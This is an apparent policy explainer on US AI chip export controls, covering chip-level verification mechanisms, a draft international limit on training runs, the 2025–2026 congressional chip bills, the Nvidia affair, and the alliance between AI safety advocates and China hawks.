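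Other mechanisms would restrict what a chip can do. With offline licensing, the chip works for a set amount of computation and then needs a new signed license. If a smuggler takes the chip to China, the issuer can refuse to renew its license. Another design would let a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Buyers could use such a group to run finished models but would struggle to combine many groups to train a very large model.

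No US rule requires any of these mechanisms. Offline licensing would work much like the kill switches that Nvidia opposes, and many foreign buyers would see a renewable American license as a threat to their data centers. An attacker who stole the key for signing licenses could also do great damage.

A chip's owner also has unlimited time to attack it physically. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on Intel and AMD processors. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys used to prove that the processor was running in a protected mode. They could then defeat the protected mode of Nvidia chips in the same kind of server. Secure designs may still be possible, but a government should not rely on such proof from today's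 servers when their owner has a strong reason to cheat.

### Checking an international limit on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that used more than 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. They would also monitor runs above 10^22 operations and restrict research that could make the limits useless.

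Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to declare it and move it to a monitored site. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. A cheat who wanted a result sooner would need many more chips, which would be easier to find. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a monitored site were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

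Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out a less drastic check in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It would work like this:

1. During training, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the owner cannot erase the record.
2. The developer keeps a full account of the run, including the data, the program and copies of the weights at many points.
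3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask the developer to show where their fingerprints fit in the account.
4. The inspectors repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the account is true.

The inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for a banned run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

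*chance of catching the run* = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The sample only works if the inspectors have a complete list of chips, because they could not pick one in a data center they did not know about. Shavit therefore also wanted governments to track chips from the factory.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues expanded on this in a 2025 paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which described six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A country that defeated one check would still have to get past the others. They warned that many of the devices did not exist yet or had not faced serious attacks. The paper's rules also concerned systems with thousands of chips, while MIRI's draft would require inspectors to find clusters of a few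 dozen.

### Who would control the checks

Export enforcement and a treaty would both need chips with keys that are hard to extract, and good records of where the chips are. A program to track exports could pay to develop these chips and records.

But a treaty would have to check much more. BIS wants to know whether a restricted chip has reached a prohibited user, and it can ignore small amounts of computing power. A Chinese company that rented just under the November rule's limit could perform 10^24 operations in about six weeks, again at 40% of top speed. This would be legal under the rule but use up the entire allowance for a training run under MIRI's draft. The Chip Security Act also leaves out chips inside the United States. Chinese inspectors would probably want to start with those, because the largest American training runs take place there.

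Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to hide chips. Under a treaty, they would have to declare every large cluster, including any built with smuggled hardware, so the United States might have to promise not to punish the owners. China has responded to the controls by making more of its own chips, which American companies did not design and cannot vouch for.

The biggest conflict is over who controls the checks. For export enforcement, it makes sense for Nvidia or a US agency to issue the chip's credentials, run the landmark servers and decide what counts as a failed check. China would have no good reason to accept a treaty on those terms, because American officials could secretly approve their own violations, collect commercial secrets, or use a license system to shut down Chinese data centers in a crisis. The US would have the same objections to a system run by Huawei.

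A shared system would need checks that neither government could change alone. For example, each country could take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices before the rest went into use, and changes to the devices' software could require signatures from both. Baker and colleagues' separate devices suit this better than features inside the chips, because inspectors could examine them without seeing the design of an Nvidia or Huawei processor. If the checks depended on the processor itself, Chinese experts would need detailed information about American chip designs to be sure that it had no hidden switch, and US export controls restrict much of that information.

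## How have the chip bills fared in Congress?

As of early December 2026, none of the main bills on AI chip exports had become law, but three were close. In 2025, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying advanced chips, passed the Senate as part of the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out of the final version. In 2026, leaders agreed to put three stricter bills into the next defense bill. Safety advocates lobbied both years, but anger in Congress over chip sales to China and a scandal at Nvidia probably did more to change the outcome.

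### Why sponsors want a place in the defense bill

Most controversial bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Senate leaders have little floor time for them. Sponsors therefore try to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorizes military spending. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than 60 years, and few members will vote against it just because they dislike one part.

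The House and Senate first write separate versions of the bill. Senior members then negotiate a single text, which both chambers vote on. The negotiators can drop a measure that appears in only one version without anyone voting against it. By custom, they also ask for the consent of the committees that normally handle the subject. For export controls, those are the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, so an unwilling chairman of either one can keep a popular measure out.

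### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was the main sponsor of the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. It would have given American buyers a right of first refusal on advanced AI chips. Before selling one to China or another "country of concern," the seller would have had to certify that the sale would not create a backlog for American customers or reduce the capacity available to make their chips.

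Suppose Nvidia could make 100,000 chips in a quarter. Under the bill, if American customers ordered 90,000, Nvidia could offer the other 10,000 to Chinese buyers, provided the ordinary export rules allowed the sale. If American customers ordered 110,000, it could not sell any to China. The bill would therefore have worked like a ban during a long shortage and done almost nothing during a glut.

The countries of concern were those under a full US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and any country that the Director of National Intelligence found to host one of those countries' military or intelligence facilities. Supporters said that the bill placed no restrictions on partners and allies, although some early press coverage had said it covered allies too. The clause on foreign facilities could have covered a few partners, such as Djibouti, which hosts both a Chinese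 naval base and a large American one.

### The case for selling to Americans first

On September 9, 2025, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to senators asking them to keep the bill in the Senate's draft of the NDAA. Oren Cass, founder of American Compass, a conservative think tank that favors industrial policy, also signed the letter. Carson and Cass called the bill "America First" and "pro-innovation."

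They mainly argued, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), that every advanced chip sold to China left fewer for American buyers. Chips for both markets need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Some analysts expected packaging to remain a bottleneck through 2028. In late 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out for about 12 months, and Carson and Cass said such backlogs pushed startups and universities to the back of the queue. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had reopened sales of the H20 to China and was considering a Blackwell chip designed for the Chinese market.

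Nvidia had said there was no real shortage. Carson and Cass answered by quoting what Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025: "Everything's sold out. H100s sold out. H200s are sold out." They added that if chips were plentiful, the bill would cost Nvidia nothing, because it could fill every American order and then sell to China.

The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia said in early September that its cloud customers had rented out all the H100s and H200s they had running, but that Nvidia could still fill new orders for those chips. It also had H20s built before the April 2025 ban, and selling those would not have reduced the supply for other customers. The scarcity argument was much stronger for the planned Blackwell model, which would have needed the newest production lines.

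Carson and Cass also cited reports that smugglers had taken at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Smuggling on that scale shows strong Chinese demand, but the GAIN AI Act would have had little effect on smugglers, who buy through front companies in other countries.

The letter did not mention catastrophic risks from AI, and the bill only partly fits the safety case for export controls. Dario Amodei, for example, argued that slowing China would let American developers keep their lead without hurrying. The GAIN AI Act would have slowed Chinese developers only by giving more chips to American ones, who could have used them to go faster. Carson presented this as a benefit, saying in a later statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that if the country wanted its labs to develop the best AI, the solution was to "sell the chips to U.S. labs first."

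That statement accompanied a second letter, which national security figures sent to congressional leaders the week Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, for trade talks. The two presidents discussed chip sales, and the signers wanted Congress to limit what Trump could offer. The signers included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; David Feith, who had worked on the National Security Council; Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary of homeland security; and Chris McGuire, who had helped design the 2022 controls.

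ARI contributed by finding allies whom Republicans would listen to and giving them an economic argument. Amazon and Microsoft also backed the bill. Both buy enormous numbers of Nvidia's chips and would have been near the front of the queue for them.

### Objections, and the bill's removal

Besides Nvidia, the bill's critics included analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Brookings Institution, two large Washington think tanks.

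A right of first refusal is hard to administer when customers order a year ahead. Nvidia nearly always has unfilled American orders, and officials would have had to decide which of them counted as a backlog, distinguishing customers whose chips were late from those still waiting for their own data centers to be finished. American buyers would also have had a reason to order more than they needed, since their orders could delay a competitor's. A company that certified a sale wrongly would have risked punishment, so the bill could have discouraged some sales even when chips were plentiful.

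Startups and universities might not have benefited either. The bill gave American buyers priority over Chinese ones but gave small American buyers no priority over large ones, so Amazon or Microsoft could have taken most of the extra chips. Because the bill also didn't address renting, an American company could have used its priority to buy chips for a data center in Malaysia and then rented them to a Chinese developer.

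These weaknesses probably didn't defeat the bill. In October 2025, the Senate passed its version of the NDAA, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20. The House version had no equivalent, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. According to Faisal, Nvidia lobbied for its removal with White House support. The final text, which congressional leaders published on December 7, left it out. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

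The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2026 to carry out Trump's decision requires that sales to China not delay American customers, a condition that closely resembles the test in the GAIN AI Act. ARI therefore got something like the safeguard it had asked for, but as part of a policy that moved in the opposite direction.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to Trump's decision by introducing the AI OVERWATCH Act later in December 2025. Mast wanted Congress to review sales of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries much as it reviews large weapons sales.

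For weapons, the process works like this:

1. The administration tells Congress about a proposed sale, including the buyer and what it would receive.
2. Congress has a fixed time to object, usually 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close allies.
3. To stop the sale, both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval.
4. The president can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto.

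The last step greatly weakens the power. If every member voted, opponents of a sale would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. It came closest in 1986, when the Senate fell one vote short of overriding Ronald Reagan's veto of a resolution against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against weapons sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them.

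Congress cannot give itself a veto over chip sales that bypasses the president. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress may not overturn an executive decision without presenting a bill or joint resolution to the president. A president who has just approved a chip sale is likely to veto a resolution against it.

The review could still change what an administration does. Officials would have to defend each sale to members of Congress before it happened, and a company would not know for a month whether its license would go through. Administrations often consult the committees first on arms sales, and sometimes delay or alter a sale to avoid a public fight. BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, so Congress would also learn from the notifications about sales it might otherwise discover much later.

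The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–2 on January 21, 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. The committee approved the Chip Security Act without opposition in March. Both votes came long before the Nvidia scandal, so Republicans on the committee were already willing to restrict chip exports against the administration's wishes.

In July, senators moved to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the Senate's version of the NDAA. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the US and China. The House passed its own version of the $1.15 trillion defense bill that month by only 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The narrow margin gave Republican leaders a reason to look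 for additions that Democrats liked, and restrictions on chips for China were among the few candidates.

The process then slowed. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the version passed by the full House with one that had got only as far as the Senate Armed Services Committee. The chip bills were in much the same position as the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. They were in the Senate's text, and the White House and Nvidia still had time to get them removed.

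### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would pressure allies to adopt American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restrict these sales, but their rules differ, so Dutch and Japanese companies can sometimes sell Chinese factories machines that American companies may not. If allies did not adopt the American restrictions, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines.

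The original bill would also have banned servicing. Chipmaking machines need spare parts, repairs and software updates, which the manufacturer's engineers often have to supply. A sales ban doesn't affect machines already in Chinese factories, but without servicing they would gradually become less reliable.

Of the three bills, the MATCH Act is closest to the equipment controls that researchers at Georgetown's CSET recommended before 2022. But Khan, one of those researchers, also wanted the producing countries to act together. The MATCH Act relies on threats to get allies to cooperate, which could work or could make them less willing to help with later controls.

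The Dutch government has objected strongly to the MATCH Act. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and it earns some of its income by servicing machines it has already sold. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the government considered the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners. Faisal (2026) reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami.

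### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at the cloud company Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days later.

On November 12, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limits on chip exports to China and saw "a developing consensus in Congress." According to Reuters, lawmakers from both parties were calling for tougher restrictions, and a Senate aide said that congressional Republicans were keen to put them in the defense bill. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* also described many Republicans signaling support.

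The administration tried to limit the damage from the scandal. On November 16 the Commerce Department released its rule on rented computing power. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. A few days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). The White House also wanted Huang back. He later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

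Congress kept pursuing the chip bills, partly because the affair had drawn attention to how many chips the government had approved for sale to China. On November 19 Mast's committee published Commerce Department records showing licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send. Of the licensed chips, 150,000 were for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to the list only after getting their licenses.

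The number of licenses is more than six times the best-known estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024. This suggests that a bill aimed only at smuggling would leave out a potentially larger flow, which only BIS's licensing decisions and Chinese policy were limiting. The comparison does not show that more chips arrived legally than illegally, because a license does not guarantee delivery and Beijing has held up most of the H200s.

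Huang answered questions from House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1 and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

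The most important change came from the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. He backed the chip bills for the first time on the morning of the hearing, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, and Scott's was the last approval needed.

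Scott and the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, viewed AI itself differently. At the hearing transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott spoke of a race that the United States had to win. Warren wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence," which is closer to what many safety advocates want. But she said that whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had not met any American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

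There are no roll-call votes from both before and after the scandal to compare, so it is unclear how many members changed their minds. The bills already had large majorities in committee, so the affair probably mattered more by making it politically harder for Republican leaders to side with Nvidia and the White House. It would be hard to credit safety advocates with that, since ARI had campaigned hard in 2025, without a scandal, and lost. But advocates had spent more than a year arguing for restrictions, which helped ensure that Congress had detailed bills ready when the scandal broke.

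### The deal of December 3

The agreement covers three bills. Faisal's account, which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, gives these terms:

| Bill | What it would do under the deal |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips; restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers |
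| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment; require US permission to service restricted machines in China |

The 18-month bar is stronger than the review because it would make a sale illegal unless Congress changed the law, whereas the review would let a sale go ahead unless Congress stopped it. The bar would have little immediate effect on Chinese companies, which already have almost no lawful way to buy a Blackwell chip. It would mainly constrain the president, who could no longer offer such chips to Beijing in trade talks.

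If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026 and the period began immediately, the bar could end in June 2028, about seven months before his term does. He could then approve sales again, subject to the 30-day review. In December 2025, Ricketts and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed a longer, 30-month freeze in a separate bill, the SAFE Chips Act.

The H200 would remain available case by case, which makes the deal easier to reconcile with Bessent's position on older chips. Congress would presumably get 30 days to object to new H200 licenses, but it would still need a two-thirds majority to overcome a veto. The terms Faisal describes do not settle what would happen to the hundreds of thousands of chips BIS has already licensed.

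Even so, the deal goes much further than the GAIN AI Act would have. That bill would have let Nvidia sell any chip that the export rules allowed once American customers had their chips, whereas the new ban would apply even if American companies had more Blackwells than they could use. The ban would also do less to speed up American developers, so it is closer to Amodei's argument for controls.

Negotiations weakened the MATCH Act. ASML and other foreign suppliers would need a license to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban. The effect would depend on BIS's license policy, since refusing requests by default would be nearly the same as a ban, while approving most of them would let the factories keep running much as before. Congress would again be leaving an important decision to an agency it has criticized as too lenient toward China.

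Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed the language on remote access in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

### Whether it will become law

When Faisal wrote on December 4, congressional leaders had not yet published the final NDAA, although Bloomberg had reported that they might within days. Neither chamber had voted on it. The wording could still change, and even small changes, such as to the definition of a Blackwell-class chip, can matter a great deal.

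Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chip exports (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Steinhauser campaigns for such measures and his estimate was a guess, but the odds are probably better now that Scott has agreed.

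Darrell West, of Brookings, told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wanted more military spending and money for the war with Iran. That is likely but not certain, since Trump vetoed the NDAA in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode that veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

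An override would be harder this time if the final bill were as divisive as the one the House passed by four votes in July. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the chip measures in the new Congress.

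## Why did safety advocates ally with China hawks, and what did the alliance cost?

Safety advocates allied with China hawks because both groups wanted to keep advanced chips out of China, and because members of both political parties would listen to a national security argument. Their joint letters discussed the Chinese military, smuggling and American leadership in AI, but left out the danger of losing control of AI. The alliance has given advocates powerful partners on chip policy, with few visible drawbacks. It may do them more harm on other issues, because the tech industry also uses competition with China as an argument against safety rules.

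### The partners and what they want

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) is a think tank that favors tough policies toward China, Iran and other American adversaries. Its lobbying arm, FDD Action, supports location checks on chips because it believes the United States is in a "global AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party." FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) is a joint letter asking congressional leaders to add five measures to the annual defense bill. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI signed it with analysts from FDD, the Heritage Foundation, the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute.

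David Feith, a former National Security Council official, also signed. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that month, Feith (2026) said compute would likely decide the competition with China, because it lets a country train larger models and run more experiments. Safety advocates agree that compute is important, but many of them consider ever larger models dangerous no matter who trains them.

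Other conservative partners put more weight on the economy. In August 2026 American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation joined Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, in asking House Republican leaders to support the three chip bills. In the letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation published as *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), they argued that legal sales to China worsened chip shortages at home. They also quoted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan on denying compute to adversaries, which made it easier for Republicans to back the bills without seeming to oppose the president.

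The populists around Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, distrust the tech companies themselves. Senator Jim Banks promoted the GAIN AI Act on Bannon's podcast in 2025, saying nothing was more "America First" than keeping chips from the country's enemies (*Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*). Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* that Humans First, a conservative group that wants stronger AI safeguards, had put chip controls in its "America First AI Policy." But the populists disagree among themselves, and Laura Loomer, a prominent pro-Trump activist, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act.

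Democrats have other complaints. Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia of serving large Chinese companies "at the expense of U.S. startups and small businesses" in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the administration of using export controls as leverage in tariff talks, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026). By opposing chip sales, Democrats can criticize a very large company and a Republican president while sounding tough on China.

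Some companies also stand to gain, as Microsoft and Amazon did from the GAIN AI Act. But in a 2026 letter, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represents both, asked Congress to drop the three chip bills. Anthropic supports all three and left the association over the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026).

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs enormous numbers of chips, so it would probably benefit from the bills. Amodei has also argued for controls on safety grounds for years. Since Anthropic's interests and stated beliefs favor the same policy, its support does not show which matters more to the company.

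### Which reasons the campaigns give

Five campaign texts from 2025 and 2026 show how safety groups have argued for chip controls in public.

Twenty people signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025) in July, after the administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. They argued that the H20 was better than the more tightly restricted H100 at running finished models, and that the Chinese military would use the H20 for autonomous weapons and battlefield decisions. They called the sales a question of national security, not trade.

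Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* in September 2025. Its signers mostly discussed the supply of chips for American companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, published the same month, has a section headed "AI Chips Decide the AI Race." The fourth text is the June 2026 letter that FDD Action published. The last is Rocco's statement for ARI on the three chip bills, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

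| Text | Chinese military | Smuggling | American competitiveness | Catastrophic risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, H20 letter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, GAIN AI letter | Only in general terms | Yes | Main reason | No |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund, case for the Chip Security Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDD Action, joint letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
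| Rocco, statement on the three bills | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

These reasons overlap with the safety case in one important way. Amodei also fears what the Chinese government could do with powerful AI to other countries and its own citizens. The Action Fund wrote about the surveillance of Uyghurs, and the signers of the June 2026 letter wrote about censorship.

But none of the five texts argues that a longer lead would give American developers more time to make their systems safe, or that fewer competitors would be easier to coordinate. They also don't call on American developers to do anything with a lead. If Congress acted on these texts alone, it would restrict China and leave American companies free to develop AI as fast as they liked.

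Some of the arguments even favor speed, including ARI's case for the GAIN AI Act. The Action Fund wrote that the United States could use its compute advantage to deploy more AI across its economy.

### Why they chose this language

Safety advocates had already seen their opponents use arguments about China effectively in Washington. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta that Nvidia had more recently joined. The companies argued that strict safety rules would give away America's lead over China, and some lawmakers who had spoken of frightening scenarios then toned down their language. Chip exports were one of the few issues on which the same worry about China helped safety advocates.

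In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, said, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Trump's election in 2024 gave advocates another reason to ally with China hawks. Many groups had built their arguments for the Biden administration, and rapid progress in AI had convinced some of them that the most important systems might arrive before Trump left office. Leicht's essay *The Real Sycophancy Problem* describes a "now or never" mood in which most proposals came to include at least a few lines about beating China or securing American leadership.

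They also needed votes from both parties. A safety lobbyist argues in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that the movement made a mistake by relying on Biden's executive order on AI, which only one party supported, and should have insisted on sponsors from both. Chip controls easily met that requirement. According to Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds*, the fight over the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 had already split Washington into two camps, each with Republicans and Democrats.

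Some advocates also doubt that talk of extinction persuades people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, which found that the share concerned about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The essay recommends starting with something more concrete, but it does not argue that the risk is smaller. A survey of the public is weak evidence about members of Congress, who hear longer arguments and have staff to study them.

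Republicans may have been more open to the safety case than the letters imply. *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a lobbyist's account, found in 2025 that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting for the administration to take a position. Conservatives interviewed for Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* objected to AI because it might harm children, take jobs or usurp humanity's place in God's creation. Steinhauser, a longtime conservative campaign strategist, thought the religious objection was central to the movement on the right.

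Some advocates chose which issue to raise with Republicans according to the politician. Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic funds, announced advertisements praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety. The Spokesman-Review reports that a political committee affiliated with the group planned others for Pete Ricketts, another Republican senator, about his support for chip controls. A military argument suited the chip bills because they went to committees responsible for foreign policy and exports.

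### Are they open about their motives?

In 2023 Jacobin complained that many commentators credited the first chip controls to protectionists and opponents of China and overlooked the longtermists. Readers of the campaign's 2025 letters could make the same mistake, because they would not learn that some of the groups asking for chip controls also fear that American AI could get out of control.

Some people in the safety movement have made related criticisms. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, warns that some discussions of the subject hide certain truths, emphasize others and encourage people to think in terms of conflict.

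In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund praised the Chip Security Act for requiring no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes." Yet its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* supports hardware that would make chips unusable in unauthorized countries, which is very close to a kill switch. The list has no date, so the group may have changed its mind. If it has not, opponents have some reason to suspect that the group sees location checks as a first step.

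The same list is also evidence against the charge of concealment. It begins with the aim of minimizing AI's "global-scale risks" and includes chip controls alongside international cooperation and safeguards against misuse. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Action Fund's parent organization, published a long strategy that explicitly connects chip controls to catastrophic risk. The Alliance for Secure AI's communications director told Woolf that existential threats were one of the two main kinds of concern about AI.

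When Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, it listed chip controls alongside transparency rules and protection against AI-enabled biological weapons. When it later gave another $20 million, it argued that the government should have the power to block models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. It justified chip controls separately, as a way to keep democracies ahead and stop their technology from strengthening authoritarian AI.

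Many advocates reply that national security is one of their real reasons. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* distinguishes supporters who care only about existential risk from China hawks and protectionists. Its author belongs to none of these groups and wants to reduce existential risk and also hinder repression and mass surveillance. The essay counts human rights abuses committed with AI as a safety problem in their own right.

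This reply is believable because people in these circles made the military case long before it suited a Republican Congress. CSET's researchers made it before the first controls, and ARI's president, Brad Carson, is a former Pentagon official. Leicht, who criticizes opportunism, also accepts that some AI policy groups have long taken a hard line on China and should say so.

"Disguise" is therefore too strong a word, but the campaigns are selective about the reasons they give. Lobbyists normally give the reasons that will persuade their audience, and having other reasons doesn't make those untrue. This defense is weakest for the argument that chip controls would speed up American AI. An advocate who believes faster development is dangerous cannot candidly call that a benefit. Carson may well have meant it, since ARI does not campaign for slower development, but the same argument would be misleading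 from a group that does.

The researcher Zilan Qian thought that calling export controls "AI safety" made it harder to interest people in China in other safety work. Qian described Americans asking Chinese colleagues for help with research on export controls, as if everyone who cared about safety would support the controls. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, agrees that the Americans were naive and suggests that separate organizations should handle engagement with China.

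### What the alliance has cost

Leicht predicted that if groups adopted Republican language, Republicans would see through it and stop treating them as neutral experts, and Democrats would come to associate the groups' policies with the other party and reject them.

Neither has happened on chips so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three 2026 chip bills with large majorities from both parties, and the closest vote, on the MATCH Act, was 36–8. Warren began working with Banks on a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act in February 2026, after Republicans had been calling such measures "America First" for months. These votes are weaker evidence of whether Democrats would trust the same groups on another subject.

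Leicht's other warning has more evidence behind it. In 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, which ARI had supported, and said this would help America win the AI race. Leicht points out that AI policy groups had spent months using the same language. Both sides agreed that there was a race, but they disagreed about whether to sell chips. To the policy groups, winning meant keeping chips from rivals, while David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American technology.

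Companies have made a similar argument against safety rules. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site, according to Transformer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity told Congress in *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) that differing state rules on AI threatened national security.

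Safety advocates probably didn't cause much of this. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018, seven years before ARI's letters, that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Companies had an obvious reason to make the argument and far more money than advocates to spread it. Advocates probably made it slightly more respectable, especially through the researchers and officials who told the Biden administration that the first country to build human-level AI might gain a lasting advantage. Transformer, which traces that influence, discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, one of the organizations it describes.

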